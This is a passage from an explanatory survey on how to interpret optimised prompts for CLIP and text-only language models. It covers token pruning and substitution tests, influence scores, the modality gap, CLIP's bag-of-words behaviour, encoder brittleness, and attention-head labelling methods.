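3. Run the search ten times with eight tokens and different random seeds. Run it ten more times on a mixture of unrelated photographs. If grass words appear in eight of the dog runs and one of the others, they are probably connected with the dog pictures. If they appear equally often in both, the search favours them whatever the picture.
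4. Score the prompts on the held-out photographs. Compare them with 1,000 strings of eight random tokens, 1,000 strings of eight random English words and a plain caption of about the same length. The random strings show how high a score can get by luck, and the caption shows whether the search found anything that an ordinary description lacks.
5. In each prompt, replace the grass word with each of 99 random words in turn. If only two of them score as high as the original, the chance of a random word ranking that well is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 3%.
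6. Collect four new groups of 50 photographs: dogs on grass, dogs indoors, cats on grass and cats indoors. Score them all against "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat".

Steps 3 to 5 test whether the model connects grass with the dog pictures. That would be true of any model that registers the background, even if the background never affected its answers. Only step 6 tests the claim about classification. It uses the plain class sentences, so the result doesn't depend on the optimised prompt. Here is one possible outcome, with invented figures:

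| Photographs | Similarity to "a photo of a dog" | Similarity to "a photo of a cat" | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dogs on grass | 0.270 | 0.225 | 0.045 |
| Dogs indoors | 0.255 | 0.230 | 0.025 |
| Cats on grass | 0.235 | 0.250 | −0.015 |
| Cats indoors | 0.220 | 0.255 | −0.035 |

Grass raises the difference by 0.020 for both animals. With CLIP's temperature at 0.01, that multiplies the odds of "dog" over "cat" by e², or about 7. Replacing a cat with a dog raises the difference by 0.060, which multiplies the odds by e⁶, or about 400. The model relies partly on grass, as the researcher suspected, but much more on the animal. If the search had returned only grass words, a reader might have concluded that the model ignores the dog, which this table shows is false.

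An effect is easier to distinguish from chance when the groups are larger. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.03 across photographs, the standard error when comparing two groups of 50 is about 0.006. An effect of 0.020 is then more than three times the standard error, but with ten photographs per group it would be only about one and a half times.

Outdoor photographs also have different light, and the animals in them may be farther away or of different breeds. The researcher can rule out most of these differences by cutting out each animal and pasting it onto both a lawn and a living-room floor. Repeating step 6 on a second CLIP model would show whether the reliance on grass is common, but a negative result wouldn't count against the claim about the first model.

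## Which words in an optimised prompt matter, and does the model process them as language?

A search that fills eight slots returns eight tokens, whether or not they all affect the model's output, so anyone who reads the prompt as an explanation has to work out which ones matter. The most detailed evidence comes from text-only language models, where researchers have deleted and replaced tokens one at a time. Researchers have run only a few partial tests on vision-language models, and some of the text-only findings probably don't apply to CLIP.

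### Taking tokens away

*Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) compared natural text with optimised prompts that make a language model write the same thing. The researchers took passages of 35 to 80 tokens from Wikipedia and recorded how Pythia-6.9B continued each one. They dropped continuations that closely matched the original article, since the model might have memorised those. They then used a version of GCG to search for ten tokens that would make the model write exactly the same continuation. The main experiment used 208 successful prompts. They also repeated the tests on five other models from the Pythia and OLMo families, with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters.

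They first pruned each prompt by removing one token at a time, keeping the shorter prompt if it gave the same continuation, until every further removal changed the output. One prompt led the model to write "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." The model still wrote this sentence after five tokens were removed, including "proper", "SP" and "184". The remaining tokens were "pulls", "Ryan", "critics", "embry" and an opening quotation mark.

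Rakotonirina and colleagues could shorten 73.2% of the prompts, removing an average of 2.6 of the 10 tokens, so about a fifth of all the tokens were prunable. The share of prompts with prunable tokens ranged from 27% for OLMo-7B-Instruct to 86% for Pythia-12B. They think prunable tokens are a by-product of the search, which has to fill a fixed number of slots. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and other non-linguistic tokens made up 46.6% of the pruned tokens and 24.1% of the rest. PEZ also fixes the number of tokens in advance, so its prompts probably contain some padding too.

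The last token could almost never be pruned. A language model predicts the next token from its processing of the final position, so the last token directly affects what follows. One optimised prompt began with "autoimmune" and "antibodies", went on with nonsense and ended in "they", and the model continued it with "attack the body's own tissues". Most neighbouring tokens in the optimised prompts never occur side by side in Pythia's training text, but the last token and the first token of the continuation form a pair about as common as those in ordinary writing.

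### Fillers and key tokens

The researchers then took the pruned prompts and replaced each token in turn with each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in Pythia's training text. For 76.4% of the tokens, at least one replacement left the continuation unchanged. Tokens had an average of 303 such substitutes, but the median was 15 because a minority of tokens had far more than the rest.

Rakotonirina and colleagues call tokens with many substitutes fillers and tokens with few substitutes key tokens. The substitutes for a key token tend to be related in meaning. For example, "Iran" could replace "Tehran", and "Irish" could replace "Ireland". Sometimes the relation is looser, as with "meeting" or "leaving" for "forming". The substitutes for a filler often have nothing in common. The most common ones included digits, word fragments and surnames such as Moore, Brown and Smith. The researchers suggest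 that a prompt sometimes needs a number or a name in that position, but not a particular one.

Unlike deleting a prunable token, deleting a filler changes the output. Deletion alone would therefore make "Smith" look important, and a reader might look for a particular Smith. Replacing "Smith" shows that the name itself hardly matters.

People can partly tell which tokens matter. The four researchers read each prompt and its continuation, then labelled the tokens as important or unimportant. The important tokens had a median of 2 substitutes. For the unimportant ones, the paper's detailed breakdown gives a median of 35, while its main text gives 15, which is the median for all tokens together. The gap is large either way. However, the labellers were running the study themselves, and all four agreed on only 63% of the tokens in a small check. The tokens they labelled important still had 163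 substitutes on average, so some of the words that looked meaningful were fillers.

*Prompts have evil twins* (2023) tested whether only a few tokens in a prompt drive the output. It replaced each token with a placeholder for an unknown word and measured how much the probabilities of the model's continuations changed. The change was generally larger for optimised prompts than for natural ones, so the optimised prompts depended more on having all their tokens.

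Rakotonirina and colleagues counted a token as replaceable if the model's preferred continuation stayed the same, even if its probability fell, whereas the earlier study counted every shift in probability. The earlier study also tried only one replacement, which may fail even when a token has 300 acceptable substitutes. So the number of "unimportant" tokens in a prompt depends on the output a researcher measures and how much change they tolerate.

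### Influence scores and rare tokens

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, gave each token a number. They sampled continuations d₁, …, d_n from the model with the full prompt p, then computed how much less probable these became without token i:

s_i = (1/n) Σ_k [log P(d_k | p) − log P(d_k | p₋ᵢ)],

where p₋ᵢ is the prompt without that token. They call s_i the influence score. With natural logarithms, a score of 2.3 means that the continuations were typically ten times as probable with the token as without it.

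They ran this on 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters and on a small model they trained on simple children's stories. The small model's vocabulary is made up of whole words, so its optimised prompts contain no word fragments. One natural prompt was "Bob proudly showed them the picture he had just printed." The search replaced it with a prompt that began "Timothy telling None display colours page" and ended "show puzzle!"

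| Prompt | Most influential token | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural | full stop (17.82) | Bob (1.07) | picture (0.94) |
| Optimised | exclamation mark (14.04) | Timothy (2.55) | Pete (0.70) |

Both prompts depend far more on the final punctuation than on any word. The next most influential tokens are names, including "Bob" in the original prompt. Across the models, one token usually had an outsized effect and most others had little. The top token was most often punctuation in models without chat training, and most often a noun overall. Natural prompts followed the same pattern.

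An influence score can't distinguish a filler from a key token, because deleting either one changes the output. Deletion can also badly disrupt some kinds of optimised prompt. *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts* (2023) reports removing one to seven tokens from AutoPrompt-style prompts used to judge how two sentences relate. Melamed and colleagues summarise the result by saying that the prompts were highly sensitive to both the removal and the order of tokens.

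They also checked how often the tokens occur in training text, for the two models whose training text they had. The optimised prompts contained rarer tokens than the natural ones and drew more evenly on the vocabulary. On a scale where 1 means every token is equally frequent, the optimised prompts for Pythia-1.4B scored 0.93 and the natural ones 0.80. Melamed and colleagues suggest that models have had less training on rare tokens, which may give the search a stronger signal to follow. In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) blame a score that leaves out the probability of the prompt itself, much as the Bayes argument does for image prompts.

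This limits how much detail a reader should infer from an unusual word. PEZ's prompt for a skiing picture included "corrie", a hollow that a glacier leaves on a mountainside. The search may have picked "corrie" over "mountain" because the word is rare, so its presence is weak evidence that CLIP registered that landform.

### Does the model process these prompts as language?

Individual words seem to keep some of their ordinary meaning, though the effect is modest. In one prompt, Rakotonirina and colleagues replaced "Phoenix" with "Toronto", and the model's continuation changed from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". In the cases where a replacement changed exactly one word of the continuation, about 3% of the total, the replacement was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one 59% of the time, compared with 48% for the original token.

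Word order also matters, although the prompts follow no recognisable grammar. When the researchers shuffled the tokens, the new continuations had an average overlap of only 0.03 with the old ones on BLEU, where identical texts score 1. They had expected the prompt to keep its effect if the last token stayed in place, but this raised the overlap only to 0.06. Some of the tokens probably work in short groups, such as two halves of a word, and shuffling breaks these up.

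Natural text behaves in much the same way. The researchers could remove an average of 61% of the tokens from the original Wikipedia passages without changing the model's continuation, and what was left often read like a telegram. Shuffling these shortened passages was about as destructive as shuffling the optimised prompts. Rakotonirina and colleagues suggest that language models may rely on a simplified version of language in which many words have no specific grammatical role. If so, much of what looks strange in optimised prompts comes from how models process ordinary sentences.

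Optimised and natural prompts produce different activations inside the model. Melamed and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that take some of a model's internal activations as input, to tell the two kinds of prompt apart using a few activations at the last token. These probes were highly accurate, but probes of the same kind performed near chance at telling natural prompts from random ones. The probes therefore seem to detect something specific to optimised prompts, not just disorder.

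A probe shows that activations differ between optimised and natural prompts, but the model may not use that difference. Melamed and colleagues tested this by setting the most distinctive activations to zero and checking how the model's ten most likely next tokens changed. They expected a larger effect on optimised prompts, which earlier work had found to be more sensitive to token changes. Zeroing these activations had a much bigger effect than zeroing random ones, but contrary to their expectation, the effect in most layers was about the same for both kinds of prompt. Optimised prompts can therefore be more sensitive to token changes without being unusually sensitive to changes in the model's activations.

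They also traced how each layer's predictions differ between a natural prompt and its optimised counterpart. In the models with chat training, the predictions start out similar, diverge in the middle layers and become similar again in the last few, so the model reaches a similar answer through partly different steps. Readable words in an optimised prompt are therefore better evidence about the model's output than about the steps that produce it.

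### Removing words from CLIP prompts

No published study seems to have deleted or replaced the tokens in a PEZ-type prompt for an image one by one. *POET* reports that the meaningful words in its recovered prompts tend to capture what the pictures share, but it bases this on reading the prompts. *User-friendly Image Editing with Minimal Text Input* (2023) describes a method for removing redundant tokens, but it starts from captions that BLIP wrote. It settles on eight tokens because shorter prompts carried too little meaning and longer ones tended to include redundant words.

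The closest evidence on CLIP comes from classification. Du and colleagues took the prompt their IPO search found for a set of flower photographs, removed words from it and measured accuracy again. In the prompt, X stands for the flower's name.

| Text | Accuracy on searched classes | Accuracy on new classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify the unique visual features of the X flower accurately | 74.17% | 79.65% |
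| The same without "accurately" | 73.82% | 79.11% |
| The same without "Identify" | 72.67% | 78.72% |
| The same without "flower" | 65.67% | 77.35% |
| Identify X | 69.53% | 77.52% |
| X | 61.75% | 75.83% |

Du and colleagues conclude that every word contributes, and they single out "Identify". Adding it alone to the class name raises accuracy on the searched classes by 7.8 points. But deleting it from the full sentence lowers accuracy by only 1.5 points, so most of its effect overlaps with that of the other words. Deleting "Flower" lowers accuracy much more, by 8.5 points, possibly because without it CLIP does not link an ambiguous name to a plant.

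*Waffling around for Performance* supports this explanation. Adding one general word for each collection, such as "bird" or "food", to the plain template raised average accuracy from 57.34% to 58.96%, slightly more than adding detailed descriptions from a language model did. "Flower" is therefore a strong candidate for a key token, although Du and colleagues would have to replace it with other words to confirm this. The most influential word would then be one that only names the category, even though the phrase "unique visual features" suggests that CLIP inspects petals and stamens.

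Small words can matter too, though readers looking for concepts would skip them. In the template "a photo of a X", removing the first "a" lowered the score on the searched classes by 0.2 points. The paper gives inconsistent figures for removing the second "a", just before the flower's name: one shows a drop of ten points and another a drop of about five.

In the same paper, Du and colleagues removed vectors from a CoOp soft prompt with four learned vectors and tested 11 partial versions. Accuracy on the searched classes was between 72.6% and 76.3% with the first vector and between 69.6% and 70.9% without it. Accuracy on new classes was at most 70.5% with the fourth vector and at least 72.9% without it. Removing part of a prompt can therefore show its effect even when nobody can interpret it.

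Du and colleagues also conclude that removing vectors often improves performance, but their comparison with the complete soft prompt is unreliable. The figures they list for the complete prompt, 71.47% and 72.47%, are the same as those the paper gives elsewhere for a collection of scenes. For the flowers, it gives 83.97% on the searched classes and 67.10% on the new ones. If those are right, every partial prompt did at least 7.7 points worse than the complete one on the searched classes, and nine of the 11 did better on the new classes. That would fit CoOp's poor transfer to new classes and suggest that the vectors work together on the classes they were trained for.

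### What carries over to CLIP

The importance of the last token in Pythia probably doesn't carry over to CLIP, because CLIP doesn't continue the text. It compares images with the embedding at the end marker, as *CLIP Tricks You* (2026) also describes, and the final word of a prompt is one of several that feed into that embedding. The final word's position might still give it some advantage, but the experiments on Pythia give no reason to assume so.

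Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, measured how much of a prompt's meaning ends up in the end marker. They passed ordinary prompts through the text encoders of several image generators, blanked out the encoder's output for all tokens except those they were testing, and generated an image from what was left. In a generator with the T5 text encoder, "pelican" splits into three tokens, and "lic" was the only one that produced a pelican on its own.

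In SDXL-Turbo, a generator with a CLIP text encoder, 55% of the words and fixed expressions had no single token that produced the right object, compared with 11% in the T5 generator. When there was such a token, it was usually the last one in the expression, such as "square" in "times square". The end marker alone produced a picture that matched the whole prompt 62% of the time, compared with 73% for the complete prompt.

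Kaplan and colleagues' test blanks tokens in the encoder's output, after the tokens have already exchanged information, so this differs from deleting the words. But the test shows why researchers can't find out which words matter to CLIP by examining the output at each word. They have to change the text and recompute the embedding at the end marker.

CLIP similarity uses the text encoder's output only at the end-of-text token, while Stable Diffusion uses the output at every token. Deleting a word might therefore barely change the similarity but still remove an object from the generated picture. Deletion tests need to measure the similarity to support claims about CLIP, and changes in the pictures to support claims about the generator.

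Pruning also needs adjusting for CLIP. Rakotonirina and colleagues could check whether the continuation stayed the same, but CLIP outputs a continuous score, which almost any deletion will shift slightly. A researcher therefore has to decide beforehand how small a change to ignore. For a classification prompt, the natural test is whether the predicted classes change.

The distinction between fillers and key tokens should still be useful, because drawing it only requires replacing tokens and comparing outputs. The balance between them may differ, because CLIP relies mostly on the name of the main object, as *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) also reports.

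### Which words to report

An explanation should include only the tokens that matter in both deletion and replacement tests. In an invented example, a search on the photograph of the dog on the lawn returns "puppy ldnont sunday lawn", with a similarity of 0.400. The researcher deletes each token in turn, then replaces it with each of 1,000 random tokens and counts how many keep the similarity within 0.005 of the original.

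| Token | Similarity without it | Random replacements that do as well | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| puppy | 0.310 | 1% | key token |
| lawn | 0.365 | 2% | key token |
| sunday | 0.380 | 45% | filler |
| ldnont | 0.399 | 93% | prunable |

"Sunday" is the word most likely to mislead. Almost half of all random tokens work just as well in its place, but it is a real word, deleting it lowers the score, and a reader can easily connect it with a dog lying in the grass.

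Overlapping words such as "dog" and "puppy" can hide each other's effect, so the researcher should delete tokens one after another and retest the remaining ones after each deletion. Which of the two words survives may depend on the order of deletion, so the explanation should mention both.

Substitutes for a key token can also help a reader interpret it. One of Wen and colleagues' prompts for an artistic style contained "npr", which could mean the radio network or non-photorealistic rendering. If "sketch" and "cartoon" could replace it but "radio" and "podcast" could not, non-photorealistic rendering would be much more likely. If the only good substitutes were other three-letter strings, neither reading would have much support.

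## Why can readable words differ from what the model computes with?

Deletion and replacement tests can show that "lawn" is a key token, but a reader may still misunderstand how the model uses it. This mismatch has separate causes, and a remedy for one often doesn't help with the others.

### Many texts score almost the same

A CLIP similarity is a single number, but a text embedding has hundreds, so very different embeddings can have the same similarity to an image. Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross the Gap* that CLIP's training only compares images with texts. It moves two captions of the same picture towards that picture, but the loss does not control how close the captions are to each other.

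Suppose embeddings have three numbers and the image is at (1, 0, 0). These three texts match it equally well:

| Text | Embedding (rounded) | Similarity to the image | Similarity to text A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (0.30, 0.95, 0) | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| B | (0.30, 0, 0.95) | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| C | (0.30, −0.95, 0) | 0.30 | −0.82 |

In general, two texts with similarity c to an image can have a similarity to each other as low as 2c² − 1. Real CLIP texts cluster more tightly than the ones in the table, but texts with similar scores can still differ from each other. If a slightly different wording raised B's score to 0.301, the search would return B, and the reader would not see A or C.

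Near-ties are very common because there are so many possible prompts, about 3.4 × 10^37 of eight tokens. If only one in 10^20 (an invented figure) scored within 0.001 of the best, that would still be 340 quadrillion prompts. The search returns whichever one it happens to reach, so three methods could describe the same goblin in three different ways.

Two kinds of readable text can also be about equally likely to get the higher score. *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions* (Zur, Kreiss and colleagues, 2024) used images that each have two texts: a description, meant to replace the image for someone who can't see it, and a caption, meant to add information. CLIP gave the description the higher score 49.4% of the time. For a photograph of Jimi Hendrix, the description mentions a black-and-white picture and an electric guitar, while the caption gives his name, the venue and the date.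 A search could end at either kind of text, but only the description would tell a reader what is visible.

The 49.4% figure shows that CLIP has no overall preference between the two kinds of text, but the two scores may still be far apart for a particular image. Further training raised the figure to about 90%, so the original model's lack of preference comes from its training objective, not from a limit on what such a model can represent.

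A shared prompt is also weak evidence that the image encoder treats two pictures as alike. Mistretta and colleagues took photographs of dogs and cats and kept only those that the prompts "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" classified correctly. For each dog photograph, they ranked all the others by image-to-image similarity and took as many of the top-ranked images as there were dogs in the collection. On average, 26.8% of these were cats, so the image encoder often placed a dog closer to some cats than to other dogs.

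### Images and texts occupy different regions

CLIP puts images and texts in the same space, but in separate parts of it. Researchers call this the modality gap, and they usually measure it as the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. All embeddings have length 1, so the distance could be anything from 0 to 2. Mistretta and colleagues measured it on everyday photographs and their captions:

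| Model | Modality gap |
| --- | --- |
| CLIP, two sizes | 0.82 |
| OpenCLIP, two sizes | 0.80 and 0.82 |
| SigLIP, which judges each image–text pair separately in training | 1.05 |
| SLIP, which also compares images with images in training | 0.49 and 0.57 |
| CLIP with further training at a temperature of 0.01 | 0.88 |
| CLIP with further training at a temperature of 1 | 0.007 |

*It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that after training, a linear classifier could tell image embeddings from text embeddings without error. The average similarities show the same separation. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* found an average similarity of about 0.3 between two captions or two images, but about zero between an image and a caption. These averages are over pairs in general, and an image's own caption scores higher.

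Researchers disagree about why there is a gap between image and text embeddings. *Mind the Gap* (2022) traced it to the random starting state of the two encoders, which put images and texts in separate narrow cones, and argued that training then keeps them apart. It also found that embedding size makes little difference, since models with 64 to 512 numbers per embedding all had a gap of 0.34 or 0.35. *It's Not a Modality Gap* started training with no gap, and one still appeared, which points to the training loss as a cause. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews these accounts and concludes that nobody yet has a mechanistic explanation.

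Ordinary sentences stay on the text side of the gap between text and image embeddings, so even a perfect caption has a low similarity to its picture. Freely adjusted vectors can cross this gap. Mistretta and colleagues put learned vectors after the words "a photo of" and optimised them to match a given image. The loss came close to zero only when they used several vectors. With four vectors, the result worked best for finding similar images after 17 steps, when its similarities to images were distributed like those of ordinary text. After 1,000 steps, the prompt's embedding was close to a copy of the image's own embedding, its similarities looked like those between two images, and the advantage had gone.

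Hard prompts fall somewhere between sentences and free vectors. Their tokens are real, but nobody would write them in that order, so their effect on the model may differ from what the words mean to a reader, though less than with free vectors. Mistretta and colleagues did not test this.

It is less obvious whether the gap makes the recovered words misleading. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that a single direction accounts for 94.4–99.9% of the squared length of the average separation, in both CLIP and SigLIP models. Suppose, then, that every text embedding is the sum of a fixed part g, which marks it as text, and a part u that depends on the content. The similarity to an image f is

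f · w = f · g + f · u.

The term f · g is the same for every text, so it lowers all the scores equally without changing their order. This effect of the gap explains why a good match scores 0.27 and not 0.9, but it doesn't favour the wrong words.

If g varies between texts, a search might find odd strings that look less like text to the model, which would raise their similarity to every image. The check for hub texts, scoring the prompt against unrelated pictures, should catch this too.

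Extra training with the temperature raised to 1 closed the gap but made the model worse at image-to-image search. Its average score was 27.0 out of 100, compared with 39.3 after the same extra training at the usual temperature.

### Nouns, word order and position

A reader takes "a brown dog on a green lawn" to mean that the dog is brown, the lawn is green and the dog is on the lawn, but CLIP's score may depend on little more than "dog" and "lawn".

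*No Token Left Behind* (Paiss, Chefer and Wolf, 2022) estimated how much each word contributes to the similarity score between an image and a text. It combined the gradient of that score with the text encoder's attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others. Across matching photographs and captions from MS COCO, nouns contributed considerably more on average than any other part of speech, including adjectives and prepositions. These estimates are indirect, because the study did not delete words and measure the score again.

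Their examples of CLIP choosing images are easier to interpret. One image-generation method makes many random pictures and starts from those that CLIP scores highest for the prompt. For "a photo of a strawberry muffin", all the chosen pictures showed strawberries and none looked like a muffin. For "a photo of a flaming dog", most were just flames. If a prompt search returned "strawberry muffin" for a picture, a reader would expect a muffin in it, but a bowl of strawberries might score just as well.

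CLIP also often fails to use the relations between words. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) gave CLIP an image and two captions, such as "orange square and blue triangle" and "blue square and orange triangle", and checked which caption scored higher. A model that ignored how the words combine would be right half the time.

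They then tested whether the information was missing from the embeddings or present but unused. For each object, they trained a linear probe to predict its attribute, such as the colour of the cube, from the image embedding alone or the text embedding alone. The test scenes contained combinations that were not in the probes' training data.

| Computer-made images | CLIP picks the right caption (chance 50%) | Probe on image embeddings | Probe on text embeddings | Chance for the probes |
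| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLEVR (coloured shapes) | 56% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| PUG:SPAR (animals) | 51% | 99% | 99% | 25% |
| PUG:SPARE (animals, positions randomised) | 50% | 95% | 100% | 12% |

So each embedding records which colour goes with which object, but the comparison between the image and text embeddings makes almost no use of this information. The probes' scores slightly overstate how much of it the embeddings contain, because probes still reached 66% on images and 85% on text when the researchers trained encoders to recognise attributes without linking them to objects. But a linear adjustment of the text embeddings, trained on captions with swapped attributes, made CLIP much better at choosing the right caption, which would be unlikely if the embeddings lacked the information.

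CLIP similarity barely increases when a prompt expresses which colour belongs to which object. If the search returns "brown dog, green lawn", the score is therefore no evidence that the model links brown with the dog. An unordered list of words is also no evidence that the image encoder lacks that link.

A word's position can matter in ways readers don't expect. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) put copies of the sentence "This is a photo." before detailed captions, which moved the informative words later. The captions still fitted within the models' length limits, but retrieval got worse in every CLIP variant. Early tokens therefore seem to matter more in CLIP, whereas in the text-only Pythia models the last token could almost never be removed. The captions averaged about 47 tokens, and the effect could be smaller in an eight-token prompt.

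### Brittle text encoders and the LEAF experiment

Readers treat "lawn" and "grass" as near-synonyms and don't notice a missing full stop. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, measured how CLIP models respond to such changes. They ranked about a million video frames against each of 190 written queries from a video-search contest, then edited each query and ranked the frames again. Their instability score is 0 if the two rankings agree and 1 if they have nothing in common, and it gives most weight to the top of the rankings.

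The average was 0.57. Synonyms and paraphrases left very little overlap between the rankings, even though they preserve the meaning. Adding a full stop also changed the results. Shuffling the words had less effect than cutting a query down to its nouns or keywords, so the other words contribute something, even though nouns matter most.

Tran and Rossetto also divided the instability by the distance that the edit moved the text embedding, and they call the result brittleness. Brittleness was highest for trivial edits, such as changes to punctuation and capital letters, which barely moved the embedding but still reordered the frames.

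Among a million frames, many will have nearly equal scores, and a tiny change can reorder them. The rankings therefore exaggerate how far any single score moved. But a prompt search also chooses between nearly equal candidates, so the same tiny changes can decide which one it selects. Whether the final prompt contains "lawn", "grass" or "lawn." may have nothing to do with the picture.

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, tested what happens to recovered text when the encoder is steadier. Their method, LEAF, retrains CLIP's text encoder on 80,000 captions. For each caption S, it looks for a version S′ with one changed character that shifts the embedding a long way, and then adjusts the encoder to reduce

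‖f_old(S) − f_new(S′)‖²,

where f_old is the original encoder and f_new is the one in training. The new encoder learns to give a misspelt caption roughly the embedding that the old one gave the correct caption. Researchers call this adversarial training. LEAF excludes changes that create a new English word, since those can alter the meaning.

The researchers then embedded 100 captions from MS COCO and ran PEZ from random tokens to find text with a matching embedding. The target embeddings came from text, so the modality gap played no part, and the researchers could compare each result with the original caption. They counted how many of the caption's words and tokens appeared in the result, in any order. They also computed BLEU, which takes order into account, on a scale of 0 to 100.

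| Encoder | Similarity to the target: ordinary → LEAF | Words recovered | Tokens recovered | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.89 → 0.95 | 34.4% → 46.4% | 38.9% → 52.0% | 8.3 → 12.2 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.86 → 0.93 | 33.5% → 49.0% | 34.1% → 50.3% | 8.9 → 13.7 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 43.7% → 54.8% | 48.1% → 60.6% | 5.6 → 12.2 |

One caption described two women waiting at a bench next to a street. PEZ recovered "along a street bench . two women crouwaited stares" from the largest ordinary encoder, and "two women wait a street while bench outside", with some stray punctuation, from the LEAF version.

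The search method was the same in both columns, so the ordinary model's encoder must be responsible for part of the gibberish. But the search also missed a better, fully readable text. The target is the original caption's own embedding, so that caption has a similarity of exactly 1, while PEZ only reached between 0.86 and 0.96. Searches on images have the opposite problem, since the strings they find score higher than the true prompts.

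A steadier encoder could help by giving meaningless strings lower scores or by making the gradient a better guide to the right words. Adversarial training is known to have the second effect on image models, whose gradients become easier to interpret. Results for the largest encoder hint at the first effect, since similarity rose by only 0.02 while the share of recovered words rose by 11 points. However, similarities from two different encoders aren't strictly comparable, so a more informative test would be to score the gibberish found on the ordinary encoder with the LEAF encoder.

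The LEAF encoders are more interpretable, as Abad Rocamora and colleagues say, but they can't simply be substituted for the original CLIP to explain it, because the more readable words would describe a slightly different model. Replacing the ordinary text encoder with the LEAF one lowered the smallest model's ImageNet accuracy from 76.4% to 73.4%. Word order remained poor in every case, which the researchers suggest may reflect CLIP's tendency to treat text as a bag of words.

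### Features without a word, and fragments that act as words

A model may respond to a feature that no word in the vocabulary describes, such as the foliage textures that seem to have made UNBOX fail on howler monkeys. The search still returns the nearest available words, and nothing in them shows that they fit poorly.

Captions can be much coarser than images. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) compared separate text and image models on MS COCO. In one example, two captions had a similarity of 0.97, but their images had a similarity of −0.06. Either caption would describe both images acceptably but leave out almost everything that distinguishes them for the image model.

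Some strings that aren't words work as if they were. In 2022 Giannis Daras and Alexandros Dimakis reported that DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI, seemed to have a hidden vocabulary. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced pictures of birds, and "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons" sometimes produced pictures of insects or other pests. They found these strings by asking DALL-E 2 for pictures with writing in them and copying the garbled letters it drew.

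Benjamin Hilton, a researcher who tried the strings with other wording, thought that much of the effect was chance. The insect string often produced other animals, and adding a phrase about style could change the subject. Raphaël Millière then showed that made-up words can work when they are built from parts of real ones. "Uccoisegeljaros", which combines pieces of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds, also produced birds. The generator splits unfamiliar strings into fragments, and the fragments keep associations from the words they usually belong to.

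Whether these strings amount to a vocabulary depends on how consistent their effects are. A word has roughly the same effect from one sentence to the next, and Hilton objected that some of the strings did not. The non-words in a PEZ prompt could be tested in the same way. If "ldnont" pushed the score towards the same kind of picture in ten different prompts, the explanation should list it, spelt as it is, alongside those pictures.

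The LEAF reconstructions contain word fragments that clearly hold some of the caption's meaning. For a caption about an office cubicle with four types of computer, an ordinary encoder's reconstruction included "computically" and "compu". Deleting everything that isn't in a dictionary would have removed that information.

### Looking inside the model

A prompt connects an input to an output, so even if every word has its ordinary meaning to the model, the prompt doesn't show which part of the network detects the lawn, or at what stage. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) and *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) present methods that attach words to internal parts of the network instead.

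| Method | What the words describe | Test that it makes possible | Where the words come from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimised prompt | an image's final embedding | change a word and score again | the vocabulary, 49,152 tokens in CLIP |
| TextSpan | the output of one attention head | switch off the head and measure the effect on classification | 3,498 sentences, mostly from ChatGPT |
| LatentLens | one patch of an image at one layer | follow the description of a patch from layer to layer | about 3 million image captions |

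TextSpan is the method of Gandelsman and colleagues. It applies to CLIP image encoders built as vision transformers, in which each layer adds its result to a running total. The final embedding is therefore a sum of contributions, including one from every attention head, a small unit that gathers information from across the image. Most of the direct effect comes from the last four attention layers, and the contributions lie in the same space as text embeddings, so text can label them. For each head, TextSpan does the following:

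1. Record the head's contribution for a large set of images.
2. For every sentence in the pool, compute how much the match between the sentence and the head's contribution varies from image to image.
3. Pick the sentence with the largest variation as a label.
4. Remove that sentence's direction from the recorded contributions and from the remaining sentences, and go back to step 2.

The method looks for variation, so a constant offset between images and texts doesn't change what it selects. The modality gap should therefore affect it less than it might affect a prompt search.

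Some heads specialised in shapes, colours, textures, numbers of objects or places. The top labels for one were "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval". To test whether the labels captured what the heads contribute, the researchers kept only the part of each head's output that its 60 sentences could express and replaced everything else in the embedding with its average. CLIP still classified 72.77% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. Random directions and single common words did worse than the sentences.

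The researchers then used the labels to edit the model, which a prompt cannot do. In the Waterbirds pictures, CLIP tends to mistake waterbirds on land for landbirds, and landbirds on water for waterbirds. The researchers used the labels to pick out the heads concerned with geography and location, then replaced the output of those heads with its average. Accuracy on the group CLIP classified worst rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Doing the same to ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five attempts, so some of the gain may not depend on choosing the right heads. In a larger model the gain was smaller, from 37.2% to 43.3%, though random heads gave none.

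An optimised prompt containing "water" would suggest that the background matters to CLIP, but only the intervention shows that particular heads carry that information and that the classifier does better without them. The sum also splits into contributions from each image patch. For one photograph, the patches showing the Eiffel Tower contributed most to the label "Photo taken in Paris, France".

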